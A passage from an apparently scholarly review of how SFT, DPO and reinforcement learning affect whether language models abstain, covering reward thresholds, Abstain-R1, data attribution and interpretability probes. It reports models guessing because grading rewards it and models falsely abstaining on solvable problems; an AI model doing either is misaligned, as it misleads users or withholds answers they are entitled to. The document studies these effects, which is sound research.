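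The experiment on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, tested abstention directly. The researchers measured how unfamiliar a question was by sampling 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones. They then trained three models. The first was trained only on correct answers, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned regardless of familiarity, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

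The third model had as much practice writing "I don't know" as the second, so practice with the phrase can't explain why the second model used it selectively. A model learns only a general rate of abstention unless the labels line up with something it can already detect about its own knowledge. But the test questions came from the same source as the training questions, so this experiment doesn't show how far the selectivity extends to other subjects.

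The result also suggests why well-meant training data can encourage a model to make things up. If an expert writes a detailed and accurate answer about an obscure chemist, the model may not learn the facts, but it is still trained on an example of answering such questions in detail.

### Preference pairs

The DPO loss for a pair of answers, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is

*L = −log σ( β [ log( π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )*

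Here *x* is the prompt, *y⁺* the preferred answer and *y⁻* the rejected one. *π_θ* is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and *π_ref* is its probability under the model before DPO. The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's increases relative to the same ratio before DPO.

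*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model is asked what sentence the accused received, but the passages provided do not contain the answer. The preferred reply is that the context is insufficient, and the rejected reply is five years' imprisonment.

Suppose, as an illustration with made-up numbers, that the model before DPO assigns the abstention a log-probability of −20 and the invented sentence −12, so the invention is far more probable. Let *β* be 0.1. At the start of training both ratios are 1, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. Now suppose training raises the abstention to −14 and lowers the invention to −18. The log-ratios are then 6 and −6, their difference is 12, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × 12) = 0.26. The abstention is now more probable than the invention.

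However, the loss depends only on the gap. If the abstention fell to −22 and the invention to −26, the bracket would again be −2 + 14 = 12, and the loss would be the same 0.26. The abstention would then be less likely than before training, and the lost probability would have gone to replies outside the pair, perhaps including one that gives a sentence of six years. Training on one pair therefore doesn't guarantee more abstention, but training on many varied pairs makes it more likely, because abstentions are similar to one another while invented answers vary.

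The data must also contain pairs in which the preferred response is an answer. Franzone and colleagues built their pairs from 100 legal questions, each with six sets of passages. Three of the sets include the passage that supports the answer, and for these the preferred response is an attempted answer. The other three omit that passage, and the preferred response is an abstention. Because the question is the same in both cases, the model can't get the pairs right by learning that certain questions call for abstention and has to check the passages.

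A model can still separate abstentions from answers by length alone if the abstentions in a dataset are consistently shorter or longer than the answers they compete with. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and each token lowers it, so short answers tend to score higher. Franzone and colleagues found that balancing the lengths substantially improved their results. However, they measured how well models rank pairs of answers, and a model that ranks an abstention first may not produce one when it writes freely.

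This leaves the Tülu models' 10-point gain during DPO only partly explained, because comparing checkpoints from before and after DPO cannot show which preference pairs caused it. The gain may have come from pairs in which an abstention ranked above a made-up answer, or from pairs in which a careful answer with caveats ranked above a blunt one.

### When guessing pays

Reinforcement learning replaces examples with a score. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −*λ*. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

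*p − λ(1 − p)*

and abstaining earns 0. Answering pays when *p − λ + λp* > 0, which means

*p > λ / (1 + λ)*

With *λ* = 0 the threshold is 0, so the model should answer if it has any chance of being right. The threshold rises to 1/2 with *λ* = 1 and 3/4 with *λ* = 3. The table gives the average reward for answering at three levels of *p*. The model should abstain where that reward is negative.

| Chance of being right | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
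|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

RLVR on mathematics problems normally uses *λ* = 0, because the program that checks the answer gives credit for the right number and zero for anything else. This reward gradually reduces abstention under GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes replies with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

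A model might give eight replies to a question it can't really answer: one lucky guess, five wrong answers and two abstentions. With *λ* = 0, the average reward is 0.125. The lucky guess scores +2.65 and everything else scores −0.38, so training discourages the abstentions as much as the wrong answers. With *λ* = 1, the average reward is −0.5. The lucky guess scores +2.12, the wrong answers −0.71 and the abstentions +0.71.

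If none of the eight replies is right and *λ* = 0, every reward is the same and nothing changes. So a reward for correct answers reduces abstention only where guesses sometimes succeed. Guesses often succeed on multiple-choice questions but hardly ever on a request for an obscure date. This may be one reason RLVR lowered the Tülu models' recall by only a point or two.

To test the effect of the reward, Kang and colleagues trained the same base model with two reward schemes. Both gave 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. In the first, abstaining also earned −3, so a guess could never do worse than abstaining, and the model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. In the second, abstaining earned 0. The penalty for a wrong answer was 1.5 times the reward for a right one (*λ* = 1.5), so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above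 60%. This model abstained more often as questions became less familiar.

Kalai and colleagues apply the same threshold to the tests that developers use to compare models. In their survey of popular benchmarks, the great majority mark each answer only as right or wrong, which amounts to *λ* = 0. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. Yet o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors by abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so the scores can favour guessing even if no training reward does. This argument is plausible, but Kalai's team did not train a model to test it.

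Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of stating the penalty in the prompt. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 on SimpleQA when the prompt did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Some of the guessing therefore depends on how the model interprets the task. But stating the penalty was not enough at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four models tested, which dated from 2025, had negative scores and would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right. The threshold helps only if the model has a reasonable estimate of *p*.

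### Abstain-R1

Abstain-R1, the 3-billion-parameter model trained to decline unanswerable questions, uses a different reward. On answerable questions, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and "I don't know" scores −1. On unanswerable questions, "I don't know" scores 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly explains what is missing, and any other reply scores 0. Replies to both kinds of question get an extra point for using the right format.

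The model is not told in advance whether a question is answerable. Let *u* be the probability that it is unanswerable, and *p* the chance of a right answer if it is answerable. If the model can explain what is missing, answering earns (1 − *u*)*p* on average and abstaining earns *u* − (1 − *u*) = 2*u* − 1. With *p* = 0.5, abstaining earns more when *u* is above 60%. When the question is certain to have an answer (*u* = 0), abstaining earns −1, and even a guess that is almost certainly wrong earns more. This reward therefore trains a model to spot faulty questions, but also to guess on sound questions that are too hard for it.

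The results in *Abstain-R1* are for a test of about 2,900 questions.

| Version | Abstains, unanswerable | Abstains, answerable | Right, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen2.5 3B Instruct) | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Starting model, five worked examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| After SFT only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| After SFT and RLVR (Abstain-R1) | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
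| Abstain-R1 without the −1 penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Abstain-R1 without unanswerable training questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

The starting model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Training raised abstention by 59 points on unanswerable questions but by less than 2 on answerable ones, so the model became much better at telling them apart. A general increase in caution would have raised both rates. Without the penalty for false abstention, both rates rise, as the reward calculation predicts.

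Most of the test questions come from the same datasets as the SFT examples, and the gains were smaller on questions from other datasets. Abstention rose from 82% to 91% on Yin and colleagues' unanswerable questions, and from 30% to 40% on Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice benchmark not used in training.

Adding five worked examples to the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9% to 59% without changing any weights. Most of the ability to recognise these questions must therefore have been in the starting model, and training made the model use it without the examples. This doesn't show that the base model had the ability, because the starting model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, had already been through post-training.

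### Removing and rewriting training examples

The last row of the table shows the result of training the model without unanswerable questions. Abstention on such questions fell from 68% to 4%, below the level of the starting model. Abstention here therefore depends on this category of training examples, but it is harder to tell whether it depends on a small number of examples within the category.

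Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, addressed it with influence functions and then checked the estimates by retraining. They took 300 questions that call for abstention, each with a suitable reply, and defined *f* as the average log-probability that the model gives to those replies. The estimated influence of a training example *z* on *f* is

*I(z) = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)*

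The term ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the example, the direction of weight change that increases the loss. ∇*f* is the direction that makes abstention more likely, and *H* corrects for how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. *I(z)* is positive if reducing the loss on *z* moves the weights in a direction that also makes abstention more likely.

In one top-ranked example, the user asked for the social security number of Alice from *Wonderland*, and the reply said that a fictional character doesn't have one. In an example ranked near the bottom, the user asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the reply compared them at length.

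For each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the researchers selected the top 2.5% and bottom 2.5% of the ranked SFT data. They then retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, changing only the selected examples. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects on abstention recall, sometimes in the wrong direction. Larger and smaller weights produced no consistent pattern either.

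Rewriting the answers worked much better. Recall rose when Luo and colleagues replaced the answers in the selected examples with abstentions, and fell when they replaced them with attempts to answer. Rewriting a random 2.5% had a smaller effect. The gains were largest on questions with no known answer or with false premises, the two types that made up most of the 300, and much smaller on subjective and underspecified ones, so the model had not simply learned to refuse everything.

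The difference was just as clear when the experiment was repeated with safety refusals in the 7-billion-parameter model. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the safety score was 0.84 after ordinary training and 0.83 after training without the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal most. It fell to 0.42 when the same examples were used to teach the model to comply.

These results fit the part of the distributed account that concerns training data. Rewriting a small share of the examples can change abstention, but Luo's team found no small share that was necessary for it. This is probably because many examples teach roughly the same thing, so the rest make up for any that are missing. The failed deletions are weaker evidence than the successful rewrites. Influence functions rely on approximations that are often poor for large networks, so the ranking could have missed a small group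 of necessary examples. The experiments covered only SFT, so they don't explain the gain during DPO.

Few studies check their estimates this way because of the cost, which *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) calls prohibitive for large models. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) tried to connect training examples to the network's internal features by simulating a single training step on each of 200 examples and measuring how those features changed. But it studied safety refusal, and the simplified model behind the analysis predicted refusals with only 64% to 70% accuracy.

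### Many examples, one neuron

The losses and rewards in this section score whole replies, not particular heads, neurons or directions. Training adjusts every weight that affects the score, but the result need not be spread over the whole network.

The toy model of one neuron, with an activation of 4 for unfamiliar names and 0 for familiar ones, shows why. The logit of "I don't know" is a baseline of −1 plus the neuron's activation times its weight. Suppose SFT uses "I don't know" as the answer for unfamiliar names and real answers for familiar ones. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the logit. For an unfamiliar name, changing the weight has four times the effect of changing the baseline by the same amount, so the weight moves four times as far. The activation then multiplies that change by 4, so the neuron adds 16 times as much to the logit as the baseline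 does. If the baseline rises so much that the model starts to answer "I don't know" for familiar names, training on the familiar examples lowers it again. The neuron is inactive on those examples, so they don't change its weight, and most of the overall change ends up there.

If the labels don't depend on familiarity, as with Kang's third model, some unfamiliar names have real answers as their labels, and training on these pushes the weight back down. The baseline rises instead, and the model abstains equally often on familiar and unfamiliar names.

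If the single neuron were replaced with 1,000 neurons, each with an activation of about 0.126 for unfamiliar names, a training step would change the logit by the same amount, because 1,000 × 0.126² is about 16. But the change would be divided equally among 1,000 weights, and ablating any one neuron would make almost no difference. The training examples and the loss are identical in the two cases, so we can't tell from them whether the change is concentrated or diffuse. That depends on how the model represented unfamiliarity before post-training.

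## Does the added abstention reflect real uncertainty?

Kang and colleagues' third model learned to say "I don't know" at a fixed rate, whether or not it knew the answer. Ordinary post-training might have a milder version of this effect, teaching a model when an abstention looks acceptable rather than when it lacks the answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, argue that this happens. When they added "Unknown" to the possible answers, models abstained on many problems they had solved without it. The effect is large, but one would also expect most of it from a model that is really uncertain.

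### Adding an "Unknown" option

Each problem in the main experiment lists some facts and a conclusion, and the model decides whether the conclusion is true or false. The problems come from two datasets, FLD and FOLIO. FLD contains artificial puzzles that take up to 20 steps of deduction, and FOLIO contains shorter problems that people wrote in ordinary language. Ling's team took 250 true and 250 false conclusions from each dataset and tested the models on them with and without the extra option. The revised version of the study uses three models from 2026.

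| Model and dataset | Right, two options | Right, with "Unknown" | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

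On average, the models abstained on 34.5% of the problems and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. All these abstentions are false, because every problem in the test has an answer. Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions on science, medicine, general knowledge and logic lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, and no model abstained on more than 7.4% of any set.

The wording of the option hardly mattered. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" produced about as much abstention as "Unknown", and so did two random words, "Triangular" and "Cerulean", which changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. Moving the option to another position changed the rate by no more than 4.1 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option can trigger abstention without any real uncertainty.

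These figures may not hold for the public models of the same names. A partner company ran the three models on its own servers, and Ling and colleagues report that these versions performed very differently from the public ones.

### How many abstentions hid a known answer?

Ling's team then went back to the problems on which the models had abstained and made them choose between true and false. They got 66.1% right. Some of that is luck, since a coin would get half of them right. Let *α* be the share of these problems whose answer the model knows, and suppose it guesses on the rest. The share it gets right is then

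*P = α + ½(1 − α) = (1 + α)/2*

so

*α = 2P − 1*

With *P* = 0.661, *α* is 0.32, so by this estimate about 32% of the abstentions hid a known answer. The estimate ranges from 5% to 67% across the six combinations of model and dataset.

The formula assumes that the model either answers a problem reliably or guesses at random. It could instead lean towards one answer on each problem, without being certain of any, and be right 66% of the time. Abstaining would then be sensible if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about twice the reward for a right one.

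The rerun also gave the models extra help. A follow-up message reminded the model that it had answered "Unknown", urged it to avoid mistakes and said that the problem "can be reasoned out". This told the model that the conclusion was either provable or refutable, and gave it a second chance to find the proof.

The original run without the option is a better guide to what the models already knew. For every 100 problems, adding the option led to 34.5 abstentions and 19.8 fewer right answers. If the models' other answers stayed the same, they had originally got about 57% of the problems they abstained on right, which makes *α* only 15%. They were right on 91% of the problems they still answered, compared with 79% of the whole set, so the abstentions were concentrated on problems the models found hard. Abstaining removed about 20 right answers and 15 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the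 penalty for an error is more than about 1.35 times the reward for a right answer.

Ling and colleagues also prompted the models to explain why they had abstained. In 95% to 100% of cases, the explanation was that the problem was objectively unanswerable, not that it was too hard for the model. They interpret this as a failure of introspection, but a failed search for a proof is some evidence that none exists.

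An example from Ling and colleagues shows the difficulty. The premises are that Jack is either an employee or a wage earner, that all employees are wage earners, that all wage earners are human, and that Jack is either a human or a phone. Jack must therefore be human and not a phone, so the conclusion that he is an iPhone is false. GPT-5.4-nano missed the last step, reasoned that the premises don't settle whether Jack is an iPhone, and answered "Uncertain", the third option in the FOLIO prompts. Ling and colleagues count this as reasoning that had reached "False", but the written reasoning supports "Uncertain".

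Another example fits their view better. The same model found a chain of five facts proving that a character called Kendra is "presidential" when it had no option to abstain, but with the option, it stopped searching when no single fact supplied a step it needed. If this is common, the option makes models give up sooner, which is a drawback even when the model is uncertain as it answers.

To test this on a larger scale, Ling's team used a separate classifier to identify the conclusion of each piece of written reasoning. It failed to recover the right label from 34.4% of the texts without the option and 37.0% with it, a much smaller change than the drop in accuracy. On the abandoned problems, however, it recovered the right label from 40.6% of the texts and the opposite label from 37.4%, close to an even split. Ling and colleagues accept that the written reasoning is not enough on its own to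 show that the models had the answer.

### "Unknown" as a reasonable answer

FLD and FOLIO both have a third official label for conclusions that the facts neither prove nor refute. Ling's team left those problems out of the main test, but nothing in the models' input indicated this. The instruction also changed with the option. In FLD, one version was to decide whether the conclusion was true or false, and the other added "undetermined" as a third choice.

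Suppose a model with no bias towards abstaining is given 300 problems and correctly expects 100 of the conclusions to be true, 100 false and 100 undetermined. It proves 60 of the true conclusions and refutes 60 of the false ones. Of the 180 problems left, 100 are undetermined, 40 are true and 40 are false. The model can't tell which are which, so "Unknown" is its best answer to all 180.

Ling's team tested only true and false conclusions. On such a test with two options, this model would solve 60% of the problems and guess on the other 40%, getting half of those right, so it would score 80%. With "Unknown" as a third option, it would abstain on that 40% and score 60%. An unbiased model that is really uncertain can therefore lose 20 points of accuracy when "Unknown" is added. In the real experiment, accuracy averaged 79% with two options and 59% with three, and abstention averaged 34.5%.

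The same reasoning applies to each row of the table. DeepSeek's score of 78.4% on FLD implies that it guessed on about 43% of the problems, and it abstained on 42%. In all six rows, the abstention rate is 1 to 9 points below the implied share of guesses. GPT-5.4-nano's score of 61.9% on FLD's true-or-false problems implies that it guessed on about three quarters of them, and it abstained on 69.4%. In the rerun, it got 52.5% of the abandoned problems right, which is no better than chance. Ling and colleagues nevertheless call this the clearest case against real uncertainty, because the model abstained on more problems than it had answered correctly without the option to abstain.

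The models also chose "Unknown" more often when it was correct, on 85.1% of the 600 problems with that label against 34.5% of the answerable ones. A model that only reacted to the extra option would choose it equally often on both. Abstention also rose with the number of steps a proof required, but difficulty doesn't explain all of it, since the rate could exceed 20% even on problems of one to three steps.

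Repeating the test is less informative. When the models tried the abandoned problems three more times, they abstained all three times on 66% of them. This rules out random variation, but a model that can't find a proof would abstain just as consistently.

The result with random words depends on the same instruction. When "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown", the prompt still included "undetermined" as a possible judgment, and "Cerulean" was the only label left for it. One model's response included the sentence "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty," so it used the word to mean "Unknown". A cleaner test would limit the question to whether the conclusion is true or false and add "Cerulean" as an option without explanation.

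The four-option questions are a weak contrast because their instruction did not mention undetermined answers. A low abstention rate is also not always a good sign. GPT-5.4-nano abstained on just 5.6% of one set of logic questions, although it got only half of them right. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a test that deleted the correct answer from multiple-choice questions and allowed models to reply that none was right. Eleven models still picked a wrong option in 12% to 98% of cases. The format clearly affects abstention, but some of the error comes from models abstaining too little in one format.

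### Confidence before the option appears

A more direct test measures a model's confidence before it is given the option to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA into four-option questions. GPT-4o answered 63.7% correctly. They then added a fifth option for abstaining, with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6%, even though every question had a correct answer. Adding an option and warning like these to four-option questions can therefore produce a lot of false abstention.

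The probability GPT-4o assigned to its answer in the first round predicted whether it would abstain on that question in the second. This confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty or topic. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, as if a wrong answer were penalized more than three times as heavily as a right one was rewarded. With a threshold this high, the model abstains on many questions it would probably get right, but those abstentions still reflect uncertainty. However, confidence explained only about a tenth of the variation in abstention by the usual measure, so other influences may explain much of the rest.

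Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 27B, a tuned open model, along a direction for confidence. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. They built the direction from cases that differed in how far the model preferred its best answer to abstaining, so it may include the inclination to abstain as well as confidence. Because the experiment covers only tuned models, it doesn't show whether tuning created the link between confidence and abstention.

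*Second Guess* (2026) relies on the assumption that such abstentions are informative. It adds "I don't know" as a fifth option and treats any change in the model's answer as a sign of uncertainty. Ling's figures partly justify this, since the abandoned problems were harder, but they also imply that the method would discard many correct answers.

### Tuning in small and large Gemma 4 models

Ling and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 4 at four sizes to find the origin of the effect. In the two smallest models, E2B and E4B, tuning raised both accuracy and false abstention. On FLD, false abstention rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. In the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters, tuning still improved accuracy, but the difference in abstention largely disappeared.

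Ling's team conclude that tuning induces false abstention and that size reduces it, but abstention fell with size only in the tuned models. The base models abstained more as they got larger, until the two rates nearly met. A large base model can evidently use an "Unknown" option without tuning, so tuning may mainly bring out this behaviour in models too small to show it reliably on their own.

Prompt format could also widen the gap at small sizes. The tuned models received the problem in their chat format, while the base models received plain text ending in "Reasoning:". A small base model may drift off topic and never state a final answer, whether "Unknown" or anything else.

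### The supervision-mismatch argument

Ling and colleagues explain this effect by pointing to a limit of training on final answers. Suppose two training replies end in "Unknown", one because the problem lacks a necessary fact and the other because the model failed to find a solution that exists. If whoever prepares the data accepts both, training reinforces them equally. The model can then learn that "Unknown" is acceptable whenever the option exists and the reasoning is hard.

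This would explain how post-training can make models abstain too little on the unanswerable questions that Kirichenko and colleagues studied and too much on solvable ones. It also fits the finding that Abstain-R1 declined more answerable questions when its training didn't penalize doing so.

However, the argument holds only if the training data rewards abstention on solvable problems, and Ling's team neither searched the data for such examples nor retrained a model without them. Abstention labels based on the model's own limits are also not harmful in themselves, since Kang and colleagues used such labels and their model abstained selectively.

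A model may abstain because it can't solve a question or because the question has no answer, and treating these two causes as the same would be harmful. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, a model's confidence in its answer indicates whether the answer is right, while a largely separate signal indicates whether the question has an answer at all. Training could therefore teach a model to distinguish the two cases, but using a single "Unknown" label for both doesn't reward that distinction.

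### Three Olmo checkpoints, layer by layer

Ling's team also looked inside Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a method called the logit lens. It takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer and converts it to logits as if that layer were the last. Leaving aside a rescaling step,

*logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ*

where *h_ℓ* is the residual stream at layer *ℓ* and *W_U* is the matrix that the model normally uses only at the end. The result shows which word the model would favour if it stopped there.

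The models had to answer each problem with one word, PROVED or DISPROVED. A second version of the prompt also allowed UNKNOWN. At each of 33 layers, the researchers measured the log-odds of UNKNOWN against the other two words combined. The table shows how much these log-odds rose when the prompt included UNKNOWN.

| Checkpoint | Rise at the last layer | Average rise, layers 26–33 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.4 | 4.7 |
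| After SFT (Instruct-SFT) | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model (RL-Zero-General) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The sharp rise came only in the last eight layers. Ling and colleagues conclude that the effect arises mainly in SFT, but the size of the rise is a poor measure of abstention because only one of the two prompts contains the word UNKNOWN. A model that has learned to choose from the listed words gives an unlisted word almost no probability, so listing it produces a large jump even if the model never chooses it. A rise of 11.7 multiplies the odds by about 120,000, but odds of one in ten million would then be only about one in 80. Some of the difference between the base and SFT models may arise because the SFT model follows answer formats better.

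The checkpoints also differ by more than one stage of training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, the SFT model started from a version already fine-tuned for reasoning, although Ling's team describe it as a fine-tuned version of the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the earlier round used about 2.3 million reasoning examples. The second round added about 2.2 million examples, including some 11,000 prompts from CoCoNot and 160,000 logic puzzles. Any of this material could have taught the model to use a third label.

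The tiny rise in the reinforcement-learning checkpoint is even harder to interpret. This model skipped SFT and preference training, so its result isn't evidence of what reinforcement learning does to a model that has already learned to abstain. Ling's team also gave it the problems in a chat format, although its developers had trained it with simple prompts, which worked much better on a model straight from pretraining. And the comparison omits preference training, the stage at which the Tülu models gained most. Olmo checkpoints from after that stage exist, but Ling's team did not run the logit lens on them.

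### What a late rise means

Ling and colleagues interpret the late rise as an override, in which the middle layers hold the correct answer and the last layers replace it with "Unknown". They inferred this from the low score of UNKNOWN in the middle layers and from the models' success in the rerun. But they did not read a true-or-false answer from the middle layers, and they name a direct test as the next step.

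The model may have reached its answer by the middle of the network even if the score there is low, because the middle layers may represent "no proof found" in a form that the final matrix can't turn into a word. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that the logit lens is biased towards some words until the very end of the network, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) warns against trusting the lens's top predictions in early layers.

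Ordinary answers also become readable only in the late layers. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, studied multiple-choice questions in an older Olmo model with 32 layers. They used activation patching, which copies the residual stream at one layer from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. Copying it at layer 24 was enough to change the chosen letter, but the letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, the model settled on the right one only at layer 29. Ling's team found the rise in "Unknown" at about the same depth, so the depth does not show whether the rise is an override or the normal process of turning a decision into a word.

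A late rise is compatible with the component account, since a few late-acting parts could be writing "Unknown", but the last eight layers are a quarter of the network, which is not a small set of parts. Within a layer, though, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that only one to four of the 32 attention heads contributed noticeably to the answer letters. Such heads might write "Unknown" the same way they write any other label, in which case they would not be dedicated to abstention. The logit lens can't settle this because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, it shows correlation, not cause.

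The distributed account can explain the same curve. Training could make small changes throughout the earlier layers that together produce the decision to abstain, which the last layers then convert into words as they do for other answers. Activation patching could test this by copying the residual stream from a run that ends in "Unknown" into one that ends in an answer. If copying it at layer 20 made the model abstain, the decision would come before the rise that Ling's team observed. This would show where the computation happens but not which weights training changed, since those could be in any earlier layer.

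## Does the pretrained model already have a signal for what it does not know?

Kang and colleagues' model abstained selectively only when its "I don't know" labels matched a signal it already had about its own knowledge. If base models have such a signal, post-training may only need to connect it to the words "I don't know". Otherwise, post-training must also build the signal, which is a bigger change. Base models carry information about what they know, and researchers have used it to make a tuned model decline almost every question about unfamiliar names. But two studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that this information normally determines whether the model answers.

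### Predicting whether an answer will be right

The claim that language models can tell whether they know an answer goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at Anthropic, mainly studied base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

In the first method, the model answers a question and is then prompted to label its own answer true or false. The probability it gives to "True" is called P(True). With 20 worked examples in the prompt, answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Without examples, most ratings were close to 50% and poorly calibrated. This method doesn't change the model's weights, so the base model must already contain some information about which of its answers are right.

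To abstain, a model must predict whether it can answer a question correctly before it has an answer to judge. Kadavath and colleagues call this predicted probability P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a small extra output to the model and trained the whole network to predict the label from the question alone.

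The table shows how well the largest model's predictions separated questions it could answer from questions it couldn't. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model could answer gets a higher score than one it couldn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Test questions | Training on trivia only | Training on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
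| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing last word of a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to the other three. If the base model had one general signal for "I know this", it should have done better. It may have several narrower signals, or the training may have created part of the signal it was meant to measure. But the predictions did respond sensibly to new information. P(IK) for an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. The training questions had come without such articles.

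P(IK) might also measure only how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. On the 650 questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B got right, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. Each model therefore has some information about its own knowledge, but a perfect predictor would have scored close to 100% for the model that was right and 0% for the other. Most of P(IK) seems to reflect difficulty that the two models share.

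A base model can have this information without using it in its answers. When the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", the largest model chose it too rarely, even after 20 worked examples.

The information also seems to survive preference training. In a quick test of models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the probabilities looked badly calibrated, but dividing all the logits by 2.5 largely fixed them. For example, if the logits of two options differ by 2.5, the division lowers the probability of the higher-ranked option from 92% to 73%. The division never changes which option ranks higher, so the training had mostly exaggerated the model's confidence while leaving it informative.

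### Sparse autoencoders

These experiments show that the information exists but not where the network holds it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it inside the residual stream with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small separate network that researchers train on recordings of a language model's activations. It learns a long list of directions and rewrites each recorded vector *x* as a sum of just a few of them:

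*a = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)*

*x ≈ b_dec + Σ a_j d_j*

Each entry *j* in the list is a feature, with a direction *d_j* and an activation *a_j*. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each active feature, so most activations are zero most of the time. As a result, many features correspond to something a person can name. Training uses no labels for what the features should represent, and it does not change the language model.

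Ferrando and colleagues used autoencoders that Google had trained on the base versions of its small open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the base model for facts about each, such as a film's director. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

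They then recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. A feature's score for unknown names is the share of unknown names on which it is active minus the share of known names on which it is active. A feature active on 60% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.55. To find a general signal, the researchers picked the feature whose lowest score across the four kinds of name was highest. They chose a feature for known names in the same way. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

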